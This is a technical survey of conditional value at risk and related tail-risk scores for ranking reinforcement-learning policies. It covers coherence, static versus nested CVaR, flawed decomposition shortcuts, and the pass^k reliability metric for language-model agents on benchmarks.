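The probability of an episode is the product of its transition probabilities, so multiplying each transition probability by its factor multiplies the episode's probability by the product of the factors. A budget of η on that product is therefore the same as a cap of η = 1/α on the reweighting of episodes.

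At α = 0.05 the budget is 20. The adversary can double the probability of an unlucky transition four times in one episode, since the product is 16, but not five times, since the product would be 32. This limit makes it much weaker than the adversary in a rectangular robust Markov decision process, which may pick the worst permitted transition at every step. Chow and colleagues argue that the budget is less conservative for this reason.

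The equality holds in general only if the state records enough of the past, such as the reward collected so far. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the current and next states, but the adversary's choice may also need to depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an episode consists of three fair coin flips, each worth 1 for heads. At α = ½ the CVaR is 0.75, the average over episodes with at most one head. To bring the mean down that far, the adversary must prevent a second head. If the second flip was tails, it must force tails on the third only if the first was heads.

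CVaR accounts for only some kinds of model error, because the adversary multiplies the model's probabilities and so can make rare events more common but cannot create events with probability zero. A simulator with a fixed torso mass of 6 may rule out the way a lighter hopper would move. A high CVaR over episodes in that simulator is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform on the lighter robot, and the tester would have to add lighter torsos to the grid. Training can cover somewhat more cases if it generates its own bad episodes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) does this by steering a generative model of episodes towards low returns, using the capped reweighting as a guide.

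### Four properties of a sensible score

Many other formulas penalise bad outcomes. A standard way to compare them comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and called measures with all four coherent. Translated from risks into scores for policies, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: a policy that does at least as well as another in every scenario never scores lower.
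- Translation invariance: adding 10 points to a policy's result in every scenario adds 10 points to its score. A fixed bonus for all policies cannot change their ranking.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling all the rewards doubles the score, so the ranking does not depend on the units of reward.
- Superadditivity: if two sets of results are added together scenario by scenario, the score of the total is at least the sum of the separate scores. (For risks the inequality runs the other way, and the property is called subadditivity.)

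Superadditivity, the least obvious of these properties, matters when a designer tests parts of a system separately, such as two robots that will work in the same building. If the score is superadditive, the sum of the robots' scores is a lower bound on the team's score, provided the robots do not interfere with each other. Superadditivity and positive homogeneity together also give a guarantee about mixing policies. If a designer has two policies that fail on different floors and picks one by a coin toss at the start of each episode, the mixture's score in each scenario is the average of the two policies' scores there, and its overall score is at least the average of their overall scores.

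The mean, the worst case and CVaR are all coherent, so coherence is not a reason to choose one over another. It does reveal problems with several popular alternatives.

### Quantiles, variance penalties and other rivals

The quantile is the simplest alternative to CVaR. It is easy to explain ("85% of scenarios score at least this much"), but it does not depend on how bad the scores below it are. At α = 0.15 the quantiles are 100 for A, 80 for B and 45 for C, so A ranks first, and it would still rank first if its score of zero were minus one million. The CVaRs at the same level are 33, 80 and 45, so A ranks last.

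The quantile is not superadditive either. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that default in different circumstances, and a similar example works for robots. Suppose two robots each score 100 in nine of ten scenarios and 0 in the other, but fail in different scenarios. At α = 0.15, each has a quantile of 100, and these add up to 200. But the pair's total score is 100 in two of the ten scenarios, so its quantile is 100. CVaR is 33 for each robot and 100 for the pair, so adding the separate scores gives a conservative estimate.

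Another common score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. A policy D that scores 80 in nine scenarios and 180 in one has the same mean as A, 90, and the same variance, 900. A and D therefore get the same penalised score whatever multiple is used, although A scores 0 in one scenario and D never scores below 80. With a penalty of 0.02 times the variance, D's penalised score is 72 and B's is 80, even though D does at least as well as B in every scenario. This violates monotonicity, which seems a serious fault in a score meant to identify reliable policies.

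The variance does work well in one special case. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if the returns are normally distributed and the candidates have the same mean, then minimising the variance, maximising the quantile and maximising CVaR all select the same option, for any α up to ½. But returns from robots that either finish or fall over often include a separate cluster of failures, like A's zero, which a normal distribution does not have, so this result gives little support to using the variance for them.

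Entropic risk is smoother. Its formula for rewards is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)],

where a larger β means more caution. The score approaches the mean as β shrinks to zero and the minimum as β grows. Every outcome counts, but low outcomes count exponentially more. It is closely related to the softened worst case that Monette and colleagues use in training. With equal weights and negative returns as the adversary's scores, minimising their objective is equivalent to maximising the entropic score with β = 1/τ, apart from the small minimum probability they give each scenario.

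The drawback of the entropic score is that it depends on the units of reward. At β = 0.01, A scores 84 and B scores 80. If the designer doubles every reward and leaves β alone, A scores 151 and B scores 160, so the ranking reverses even though the robots have not changed. The designer can avoid this by rescaling β with the rewards, but β is harder to interpret than α, which is a fraction of the scenarios.

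#### Spectral scores

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to anything outside it. At α = 0.2, B therefore ties with a policy that scores 80 in two scenarios and 100 in the other eight, although most people would prefer the second policy. Combining CVaR with the mean can break such ties. The average of the two, for example, is 80 for B and 88 for the other policy. This average gives the two worst scenarios a weight of 0.3 each and the other eight 0.05 each.

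Acerbi studied all scores that take a weighted average of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on each outcome's rank. He called these scores spectral and proved that one is coherent exactly when its weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. The quantile is not coherent because it puts all its weight on the outcome at the edge of the tail and none on the worse ones.

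Every coherent spectral score is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. So if one policy's CVaR curve is at least as high as another's for every α, that policy gets at least as high a value on every such score. Two of these scores can rank a pair of policies differently only when the policies' curves cross, as the three in the example do. Acerbi says that finance has no natural choice of weights, and that the weights express an investor's subjective attitude to risk. The same applies to policies. A designer who needs something between the mean and the minimum may still do best with plain CVaR, since it has only one setting to explain.

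### Why not use the single worst rollout?

*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) makes a practical case for using CVaR rather than the minimum. Its system steers a mobile robot among moving obstacles, which can block a doorway that looked clear when the robot committed to going through. At each control step, the system samples possible obstacle movements and simulates every candidate velocity against them. It scores each velocity by the average progress towards the goal minus a multiple of the CVaR of the risk, which is the average risk over the riskiest α fraction of the simulated futures.

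They argue that penalising only the worst future would be brittle, because one extreme or noisy sample could determine the score. The robot might then brake, hesitate or take long detours even when nearly all plausible futures were safe. Penalising the average risk has the opposite fault, because a few collisions may barely affect the average when most futures are safe.

A rough calculation supports the argument. If 1% of simulated futures contain a false collision caused by noise, a velocity tested on 100 futures has a 63% chance of meeting at least one, so the worst future would usually reflect noise. CVaR at α = 0.1 averages the ten worst outcomes, so one false collision is only one of the ten. But CVaR dilutes a real collision in the same way, so the argument depends on rare bad samples being mostly unrealistic or too unlikely to matter. The argument also applies only to random samples,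 because the lowest score on a fixed grid with accurately measured scores is not an accident of sampling.

Han and Zhu's experiments do not include a version that uses the worst rollout, so this part of the argument is untested. A version that uses average risk collided once in 60 simulated runs through narrow passages, while the two CVaR versions with the same safety filter never collided. That difference is too small to show much. The safety filter, which checks each command just before the robot carries it out, mattered far more. Without it, a CVaR version collided in 47% of runs.

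Unlike the minimum, CVaR can still distinguish between policies when the grid includes a scenario that no policy can solve. On the grid with the added frictionless floor, every worst-case score is 0, but the CVaRs at α = 0.2 are 9 for A, 44 for B and 25 for C. The impossible floor still takes up nearly half of the tail, and if impossible scenarios made up more than a fifth of the grid, CVaR at this level would also be 0 for every policy.

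### Is α arbitrary?

The most common complaint about CVaR is that nothing in the mathematics determines α, even though changing α can change how policies rank. This is correct, but it also applies to the mean and the minimum, which are CVaR at α = 1 and at very small α. Choosing either one also means choosing how much bad outcomes count.

A level borrowed from another field is a poor choice of α. Rockafellar and Uryasev list three levels common in finance, which correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. On a grid of ten equally weighted scenarios, CVaR at all three levels equals the minimum score. For CVaR at 0.05 to differ from the worst case, a tester needs more than 20 such scenarios, and many more for the average to include more than a couple of them. Very small levels also make the score harder to estimate from a limited number of rollouts.

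It is better to derive α from how far the weights could be wrong. If real frequencies might be up to four times those on the grid, setting α = 0.25 gives a guarantee that covers this error. Without such an estimate, the tester can report the values of α at which the ranking changes. A result such as "A beats B for any α above 0.5" gives readers more information than a single score and lets them apply their own judgement about risk.

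Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in α, so a small change in α changes the score only slightly, whereas the quantile can jump. A's quantile goes from 0 to 100 as α passes 0.1, while its CVaR at α = 0.11 is only 9. A small change in α can still reverse the ranking of two policies with nearly equal CVaR, but the choice between them then matters little by that measure.

### Can anyone trust the weights?

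A stronger objection is that CVaR, unlike the minimum, requires scenario weights. If the grid has three slippery floors instead of one, they make up a quarter of the scenarios, and A's CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 50 to 0. Its worst-case score stays at 0. All the doubts about equal weights and duplicated scenarios that apply to the mean therefore apply to CVaR too.

A tester who wants the CVaR at level α, but suspects that any scenario's true probability could be up to k times its weight, can use level α/k instead. Correcting the error can multiply a scenario's weight by up to k, and averaging over the tail can multiply it by up to 1/α, so together they can multiply it by up to k/α. With α = 0.2 and weights that could be off by a factor of two, the cautious level is 0.1, and on the ten-scenario grid CVaR at that level is already the minimum score. So if the weights are poor and the tail is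 small, CVaR adds little to the worst-case score.

The minimum needs no weights, but it depends entirely on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose the slippery floor's weight shrinks towards zero while A's other nine scenarios share the rest. A's worst-case score stays at 0 however rare the floor becomes, then jumps to 100 when the tester removes it. The CVaR at α = 0.2 rises smoothly, from 50 at a weight of 10% to 95 at 1% and 99.5 at 0.1%. CVaR therefore allows the tester to include a doubtful scenario at a low weight without having it dominate the score, which is useful when people have rough but useful knowledge of the frequencies.

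## What the tail is taken over: scenarios, luck, episodes or steps

CVaR at level 0.1 can measure different things in different papers. The worst tenth may be taken over scenarios, over single episodes, or over the possible next outcomes at each step, and the same policy can score 0.9 under one of these definitions and 0 under another.

### Variation between scenarios and luck within them

Suppose a tester runs two policies, X and Y, on ten equally weighted scenarios and scores each episode 1 for success and 0 for failure. X succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario. Y always succeeds in nine scenarios and never in the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of episodes overall.

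If the tester pools all the episodes, both policies have returns of 0 in a tenth of episodes and 1 in the rest, so CVaR at 0.1 is 0 for both. Any other score computed from the pooled returns, such as the variance, a quantile or CVaR at a different α, is also the same for both. If the tester instead averages within each scenario and then takes the tail of the ten scenario scores, X gets 0.9 and Y gets 0. The tester could also compute a CVaR inside each scenario and average the results, which ranks Y above X.

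| CVaR at 0.1 taken over | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes, pooled | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario scores | 0.9 | 0 |
| Episodes within each scenario, then averaged | 0 | 0.9 |

The right choice depends on whether a robot that fails can try again. If it can, and each customer's robot stays in one scenario, one in ten of Y's customers has a robot that never works, and only the scenario scores show this. If a single failure destroys the robot, X's failures are as bad as Y's, and the pooled score counts them equally.

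### Why the pooled score is never higher

CVaR is the lowest mean an adversary can produce by multiplying weights by at most 1/α. With scenario scores, the adversary can reweight only whole scenarios, which it can also do with pooled episodes by multiplying the weights of all episodes in a scenario by the same factor. Pooling also lets it give more weight to the unlucky episodes within a scenario. This extra option cannot raise the minimum, so the pooled CVaR is at most the CVaR of the scenario scores.

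An exact formula shows how the adversary splits the allowance between scenarios and luck. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, state it for the starting state of an episode, and a scenario can play the same role:

pooled CVaR at α = min over v of { v₁C₁ + v₂C₂ + … + vₙCₙ },

where Cᵢ is the CVaR of the returns within scenario i at level αvᵢ/wᵢ. As before, the new weights vᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds wᵢ/α. The more the adversary raises a scenario's weight, the closer the level inside that scenario gets to 1, where CVaR is just the mean. Against Y, the adversary puts all the weight on the tenth scenario and has nothing left to spend on luck. Against X, reweighting scenarios achieves nothing, so the adversary leaves the weights alone and takes the unluckiest tenth of the episodes in each scenario.

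A pooled CVaR is therefore a valid lower bound on the scenario version, though X shows how loose the bound can be. The two are equal when luck doesn't affect the score within a scenario. Reporting both takes little extra work if the tester already has several rollouts per scenario, and a large gap between them means much of the pooled tail comes from luck.

### Methods that mix the two

Published training methods often blur this distinction. Rajeswaran and colleagues define EPOpt's objective as the average expected return over the worst fraction of models, but their algorithm selects individual low-return trajectories. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes this selection as typical, with the algorithm running a batch of N episodes and learning from the αN with the worst returns. Those αN episodes can include both hard scenarios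 and unlucky runs of easy ones. Separating the two would take several episodes per scenario, but a trainer who draws a new scenario for every episode has only one.

The boundary between scenario and luck also depends on how the tester sets up the test. Greenberg and colleagues use a maze in which the short route to the goal crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points, while reaching the goal earns 16. An agent on the short route loses an average of 6.4 points per episode to the guard, but about 76 points in the worst 5% of episodes. If the tester treats the maze as the scenario and the guard as luck, the only scenario is scored by its mean, which favours the short route. If the guard's presence and the size of the penalty are part of the scenario, CVaR at 0.05 over scenario scores favours the long route.

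Writers use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" inconsistently for this distinction. Commonly, "epistemic" means uncertainty that more data could remove, and "aleatoric" means chance that would remain. Greenberg and colleagues instead use "epistemic" for variation that comes from the environment's conditions and "aleatoric" for variation that comes from the agent's actions. A guard who appears at random in a fifth of episodes is therefore epistemic in their usage but aleatoric in the common one, since no amount of data would predict the next appearance. A hopper's torso mass could be either, because it is a fixed unknown for one robot but varies across a production line. "Between scenarios" and "within a scenario" are less ambiguous terms.

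### The whole episode or every step

Every version so far takes a complete return, or an average of complete returns, as the outcome. CVaR of the return of the whole episode is called static CVaR. Nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic, applies the tail average at every step. It gives each state a value, working backwards from the end of the episode:

V(s) = r + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the random next state.

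Static and nested CVaR can differ with only two coin flips. Suppose each flip is fair and pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and α is 0.5. The total is 0 with probability ¼, 1 with probability ½ and 2 with probability ¼. The worst half consists of the zeros and half of the ones, so the static CVaR is 0.5. Nested CVaR takes the worst half at each flip, starting from the last. That half is tails both times, so the nested CVaR is 0. With ten flips, the static score is about 3.8 and the nested score is still 0, a total that requires ten tails and occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes.

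Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/α. Under nested CVaR, it can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α, so an episode of T steps can become up to (1/α)ᵀ times as likely. For two fair coin flips at α = 0.5, that factor is 4, which is enough to raise the probability of two tails from 1/4 to 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) uses this connection to treat nested CVaR as a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. Nested CVaR therefore has the same unrealistically strong adversary as other robust problems with rectangular sets.

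#### When nested CVaR becomes the worst path

If α is no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability, a single next state can take all the weight at every step. The nested score is then the return along the worst possible path, which is called worst-path reinforcement learning. Fair coins at α = 0.5 meet this condition exactly, since each side has probability 0.5.

When α is larger, the nested score can stay well above the worst path however long the episode lasts. Suppose each of 100 independent steps gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, every step contributes 0.8, so the nested CVaR is 80. The mean is 90, the static CVaR is 87.6 and the worst path has a total reward of 0. About one episode in 500 totals 80 or less. The α in a nested score is therefore not a fraction of episodes, and comparing it with the α in a static score is misleading.

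The nested score also depends on when information arrives. If the two coins land in the same step, the nested CVaR is 0.5 instead of 0, although the distribution of totals is unchanged. A simulator that uses shorter time steps may lower a policy's nested score even if the robot moves in the same way.

Deng and colleagues describe nested CVaR as more cautious than static CVaR because it keeps the agent out of catastrophic states throughout the episode. This is true of the coin flips, but not in general. Suppose an episode goes to one of two states with equal probability. The first always gives a return of 10, and the second gives 20 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the second state has a CVaR of 12, so the first state is the worse half and the nested score is 10, which leaves out the second state's rare loss. The static score is 7, because the worst half of all episodes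 includes that loss.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, prefer static CVaR because they consider nested policies harder to interpret and often too conservative. Static CVaR is also more practical for scoring finished policies, because a tester can compute it from a list of returns, whereas the nested score requires the distribution of next states at every state the policy might reach.

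### Why static CVaR resists step-by-step planning

Nested CVaR is convenient for training. Deng and colleagues note that, like the mean, it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Static CVaR may not, because the best action can also depend on the reward collected so far.

Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent can choose a certain reward of 3 or a gamble that gives 0 or 8 with equal probability. At α = 0.75, the four possible plans score as follows.

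| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 10 | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 6.3 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 6.0 |
| Safe | Gamble | 5.3 |
| Gamble | Safe | 7.0 |

The best plan is to gamble after a bad start and take the safe action after a good one. Every episode that starts with 0 is in the tail, so only the average matters there, and the gamble averages 4. Of the episodes that start with 10, only the worse half is in the tail, so the gamble's good outcomes don't count. An agent that ignores its first reward can score at most 6.3, even if it chooses at random between the two actions.

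#### Adding the reward so far to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott gave the standard repair in 2011. It starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Once the target y is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall, and ordinary dynamic programming can do that if the state contains one extra number. The method goes like this:

1. Choose a target y for the whole episode.
2. Add the remaining target to the state. It starts at y and falls by the amount of each reward. (With discounting, the agent also divides it by γ at each step.)
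3. Plan backwards to minimise the expected final shortfall, for every combination of state and remaining target.
4. Compare the starting targets and keep the one with the highest value of y minus the shortfall divided by α.

In the example, the best target is 13. If the first reward is 0, the remaining target is 13, and the agent gambles because the average shortfall is then 9, compared with 10 for playing safe. If the first reward is 10, the remaining target is 3, and the agent plays safe because that leaves no shortfall, while gambling leaves 1.5 on average. The expected shortfall is 4.5, so the CVaR is 13 − 4.5/0.75 = 7.

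The agent needs to remember only the remaining target, not the whole history. But the target can take any value, with no limits, so a planner cannot list all the possible states. Several researchers therefore looked for a simpler number to track.

### A popular shortcut that fails

Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level instead, in the 2015 paper that linked CVaR to modelling errors. The level starts at α and stays between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid. The method uses the formula given above for pooled episodes, with the next state in place of the scenario. When the adversary changes a state's weight from wᵢ to vᵢ, the level in that state becomes αvᵢ/wᵢ. The planner finds the best action for every state and level, and the adversary then chooses the weights.

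Hau and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state, the return is always 10. In the other, the agent can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The static CVaR is −14 if the agent gambles and 0 if it takes the certain return. No policy can do better than 0, but the shortcut gives a value of 4.

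The error comes from the order of moves. A real agent first commits to a policy, and CVaR then averages that policy's worst outcomes. In the shortcut, the adversary chooses the weights first and the agent replies. If the adversary puts all the weight on the state with the gamble, the agent gambles, for an average of 40. If the weight on that state is 0.4, the agent takes the certain 0 there, and the average over both states is 6. The adversary does best with a weight of 0.6, which gives 4. Because the agent moves second, the shortcut's value is 4 points higher than the best real policy can achieve.

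#### How the shortcut picks a bad policy

In the first counterexample only the reported value is wrong, but in a larger one from Hau and colleagues the shortcut also selects a bad action. One starting state gives a reward of 200. The other offers three actions: a safe one that gives 0, a moderate gamble that gives −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a riskier gamble. At α = 0.5 the moderate gamble is best, with a static CVaR of 50. The shortcut computes a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0.

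Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the cause. The shortcut's policy takes the riskier gamble when the risk level is above 0.5 and the safe action otherwise. To expose the safe action's payoff of 0, the adversary would have to put all the weight on the state where that payoff occurs. But this raises the risk level there to 1, and the calculation then assumes that the agent switches to the riskier gamble, which pays well on average. The adversary therefore does best by leaving the weights alone, and the calculation returns the average of 0 and 200. In actual use nothing raises the risk level, so the agent takes the safe action every time and earns 0 in half of its episodes.

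Godbout and Durand prove that the shortcut never gives a policy a value below its true static CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. According to Hau and colleagues, the error can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. They list several later algorithms that rely on the shortcut, along with an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. A tester can easily detect the error by running the finished policy and computing the CVaR of its returns directly.

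The formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. The equivalence between CVaR and a budget of modelling errors also still holds, because it does not use the planning shortcut. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition works for quantiles, because the inner problem is then a maximum instead of a minimum, and the order of two maximisations does not matter.

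The shortcut was appealing partly because one policy would serve every starting α. Godbout and Durand use the same three-action example to show that this is impossible in general. Agents that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the state with three actions at a risk level of 0.5, but the best action is the safe one for the agent that started at 0.25, the moderate gamble for the one that started at 0.5, and the riskier gamble for the one that started at 0.75, so the agent cannot choose correctly from the risk level alone. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

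### Static CVaR with a reward at every step

Methods that track accumulated reward do not have this flaw, and Muni and colleagues remove two of their practical drawbacks. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no feedback until the final shortfall is known, which slows learning. Also, when episodes have no fixed end, the Bellman operator (the rule that updates each state's value from the values of its possible successors) contains no reward, so a learner that starts with a value of 0 everywhere will stay there. The operator finds the correct values only if the starting guess belongs to a narrow class of functions.

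The new operator pays the agent at each step for reducing the remaining shortfall. If the remaining target is b and the step earns r, the payment is

b₊ − (b − r)₊,

where the subscript + means that negative numbers count as zero. In the earlier example with a target of 13, a first reward of 10 pays 10 and leaves 3 to go. Playing safe then pays 3. A successful gamble earns 8 points but also pays only 3, since nothing above the target counts, and a failed gamble pays 0. Added over an episode, the payments equal the initial target minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is unchanged.

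Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates now converge to the correct values from any bounded starting guess. They also show that the remaining target can be limited to a finite range without losing anything, so it can be approximated on a grid. If the grid spacing is Δ, the resulting policy's CVaR is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best possible. Guaranteeing a small gap can require a fine grid. With γ = 0.95, α = 0.05 and a spacing of 0.01, the gap could be up to 3.8 points.

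One run covers every starting target and therefore every α. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the agent here tracks a remaining target instead of a risk level, and each α selects a different starting target. The learning version also uses data efficiently, since an observed reward determines how every possible remaining target would have changed, and the algorithm can therefore update the whole grid from a single step.

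The test was a small grid world in which a robot loses 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. As α fell, the learned policies entered fewer craters, and they began switching to a longer, safer route at around α = 0.5 to 0.6. At small α they had a better CVaR than the policy trained on the mean. These results confirm that the method works where a table can hold every state. The hopper would need neural networks, which Muni and colleagues leave to future work.

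### How much data nested CVaR needs

Nested CVaR is simpler to plan for, but small values of α make it expensive to learn. Deng and colleagues measure the cost in samples from a simulator that can start from any state and action. For S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, they prove that the following number of samples is enough, ignoring constants and logarithms:

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ α² ε²)

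They also prove that some problems require at least

(1 − γα)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ α ε²)

For a fixed α, the two expressions grow in the same way with the numbers of states and actions and the effective length of the episode, 1/(1 − γ). They differ by a factor of about 1/α when α is small. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the sufficient number by 100 and the necessary number by about 11, and the number actually required lies somewhere between the necessary and sufficient numbers. When α is at least γ, the requirement falls to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as for the mean.

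Learning the worst path, the limit as α approaches 0, can take fewer samples than learning CVaR, even though both expressions grow without limit there. Deng and colleagues show that about SA/p samples are sufficient and, in the hardest cases, necessary, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. This number does not depend on ε or the length of the episode. The learner only has to see the worst next state once, not estimate its probability. If that state has a probability of 1%, the chance of missing it in 500 samples is less than 1%.

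The worst path, like a score based on the single worst rollout, is sensitive to simulator errors, and such an error is more likely to appear with more samples.

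## Succeeding every time: the worst of k runs

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, have a tail score of their own. The same agent given the same request twice may take different steps, because the model picks its words partly at random. Here a scenario is a task, such as changing a hotel booking, and a rollout is one attempt at it, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score pass^k is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Its opposite, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability p,

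pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.8 and k = 8, pass^k is 0.17 and pass@k is almost 1.

The older score, pass@k, comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that serve simulated customers under a company's rules. The researchers scored each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

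The two names are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes the retail result as a pass@1 of 61% and a pass@8 of 25%. Pass@8 cannot be lower than pass@1, because extra attempts cannot reduce the chance of at least one success.

Testers estimate both scores from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. The estimate of pass^k is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all successes:

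pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If k = n, pass^k is the share of tasks solved on every run. The two scores can be far apart even for a strong model. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 17 programming tasks from engineering simulation, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%.

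### The minimum as a weighted average of quantiles

The lowest of k results is 1 only if every attempt succeeds, so pass^k is the expected minimum of k attempts. For any distribution of returns, the expected minimum is a weighted average of the quantiles. If q(u) is the quantile at level u, then

E[lowest of k] = ∫₀¹ k(1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹ q(u) du.

The chance that all k draws land above level u is (1 − u)ᵏ, which determines the weights. They decrease from the worst outcomes to the best and meet Acerbi's other conditions for a coherent spectral score, so for a single task the expected minimum is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. At k = 8, the worst tenth of outcomes gets 57% of the weight and the better half gets 0.4%.

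The expected minimum of k runs gives no outcome more than k times its original weight, so it is never below CVaR at level 1/k. For a task with a 90% success rate, pass^8 is 0.43 and CVaR at level 1/8 is 0.2. Pass@k instead puts the most weight on the best outcomes, so it is not coherent.

### Unreliable tasks and impossible tasks

Pass^k belongs to the same family as CVaR, but it takes the tail over attempts at each task and then a plain average over tasks. Suppose policy X succeeds 90% of the time at every task, while policy Y always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails the tenth. Pass^k ranks Y higher for any k above 1, whereas CVaR over the tasks' success rates would rank X higher.

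| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| pass@8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CVaR at 0.1 over tasks | 0.9 | 0 |

X has a low pass^8 because it fails some of its runs on every task. The task that Y never completes lowers its pass^8 by 0.1, the same amount by which it lowers its mean success rate. For a given mean success rate, pass^k is highest when all the failures fall on tasks that the agent never completes. If every task had the same success rate, pass^k would be the mean success rate raised to the power k, and any variation between tasks raises pass^k above that value. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the same inequality for any condition that repeated runs share, such as a prompt template.

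A company could reasonably prefer Y. If it knows which task always fails, it can send that task to a person, whereas X could fail on any task. But this works only if the test includes the tasks customers will bring.

Y's pass^8 of 0.9 applies only when the agent repeats a single task eight times, though it is easy to misread as the chance of getting through a day's work. If an agent handles eight tasks drawn at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸ = 0.43 for both X and Y.

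A similar pattern occurs in *Bank-World* (2026), where agents attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, the agent based on Claude Opus succeeded on all eight attempts at six tasks, compared with one task for Grok and none for Gemini. This gave it the best pass^8, at 24%. But it also failed every attempt at eight tasks, compared with five for Grok and six for Gemini. A score based on the worst third of tasks would put Opus last, though only by a few hundredths.

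Most failures can come from tasks that an agent fails every time. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each tried 108 tool-use tasks three times. The models succeeded all three times on 12.5% of model-task pairs, failed all three times on 65% and had mixed results on 22.5%. The pairs that always failed therefore produced about 85% of all failures. These were older models, and the best succeeded 39% of the time. Stronger agents may have a larger share of mixed results.

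An agent can also fail almost completely on one group of tasks without this showing in its overall pass^k. On one group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 0.11 for the other two. A tester can find such failures by scoring each group separately or by taking CVaR over tasks.

### Eight successes in ten runs

The estimate of pass^k for a single task is very noisy when k is close to n. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 0.022. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row. That is a mistake, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 would have a 17% chance.

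The estimator is unbiased, but this is a statement about its average over many tests. With ten runs and a true rate of 0.8, the possible results are:

| Successes in ten runs | Probability | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.022 |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0 |

These estimates average 0.17, as they should, but most of that average comes from the 11% of tests in which every run succeeds. A single test gives an estimate near 0.17 only when exactly nine runs succeed.

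The obvious alternative is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. This gives 0.17 for eight successes in ten, which looks right, but over many tests it averages 0.29. Lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain this bias and give the exact variance of the unbiased estimate:

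Σ over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ)

The fraction is the chance that two random sets of k runs have r runs in common. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.30, nearly twice the quantity being estimated. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, so pass^8 from ten runs can be a usable score for a large benchmark even though it is nearly useless for one task.

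Running each task more times does not make up for having too few tasks. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 0.073 for the agent's mean success rate on tasks of that kind. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, which is far too small.

All of this assumes that the runs of a task are independent. If a server outage causes ten runs to fail together, the tester has observed one chance event rather than ten independent failures.

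### Models of late 2026

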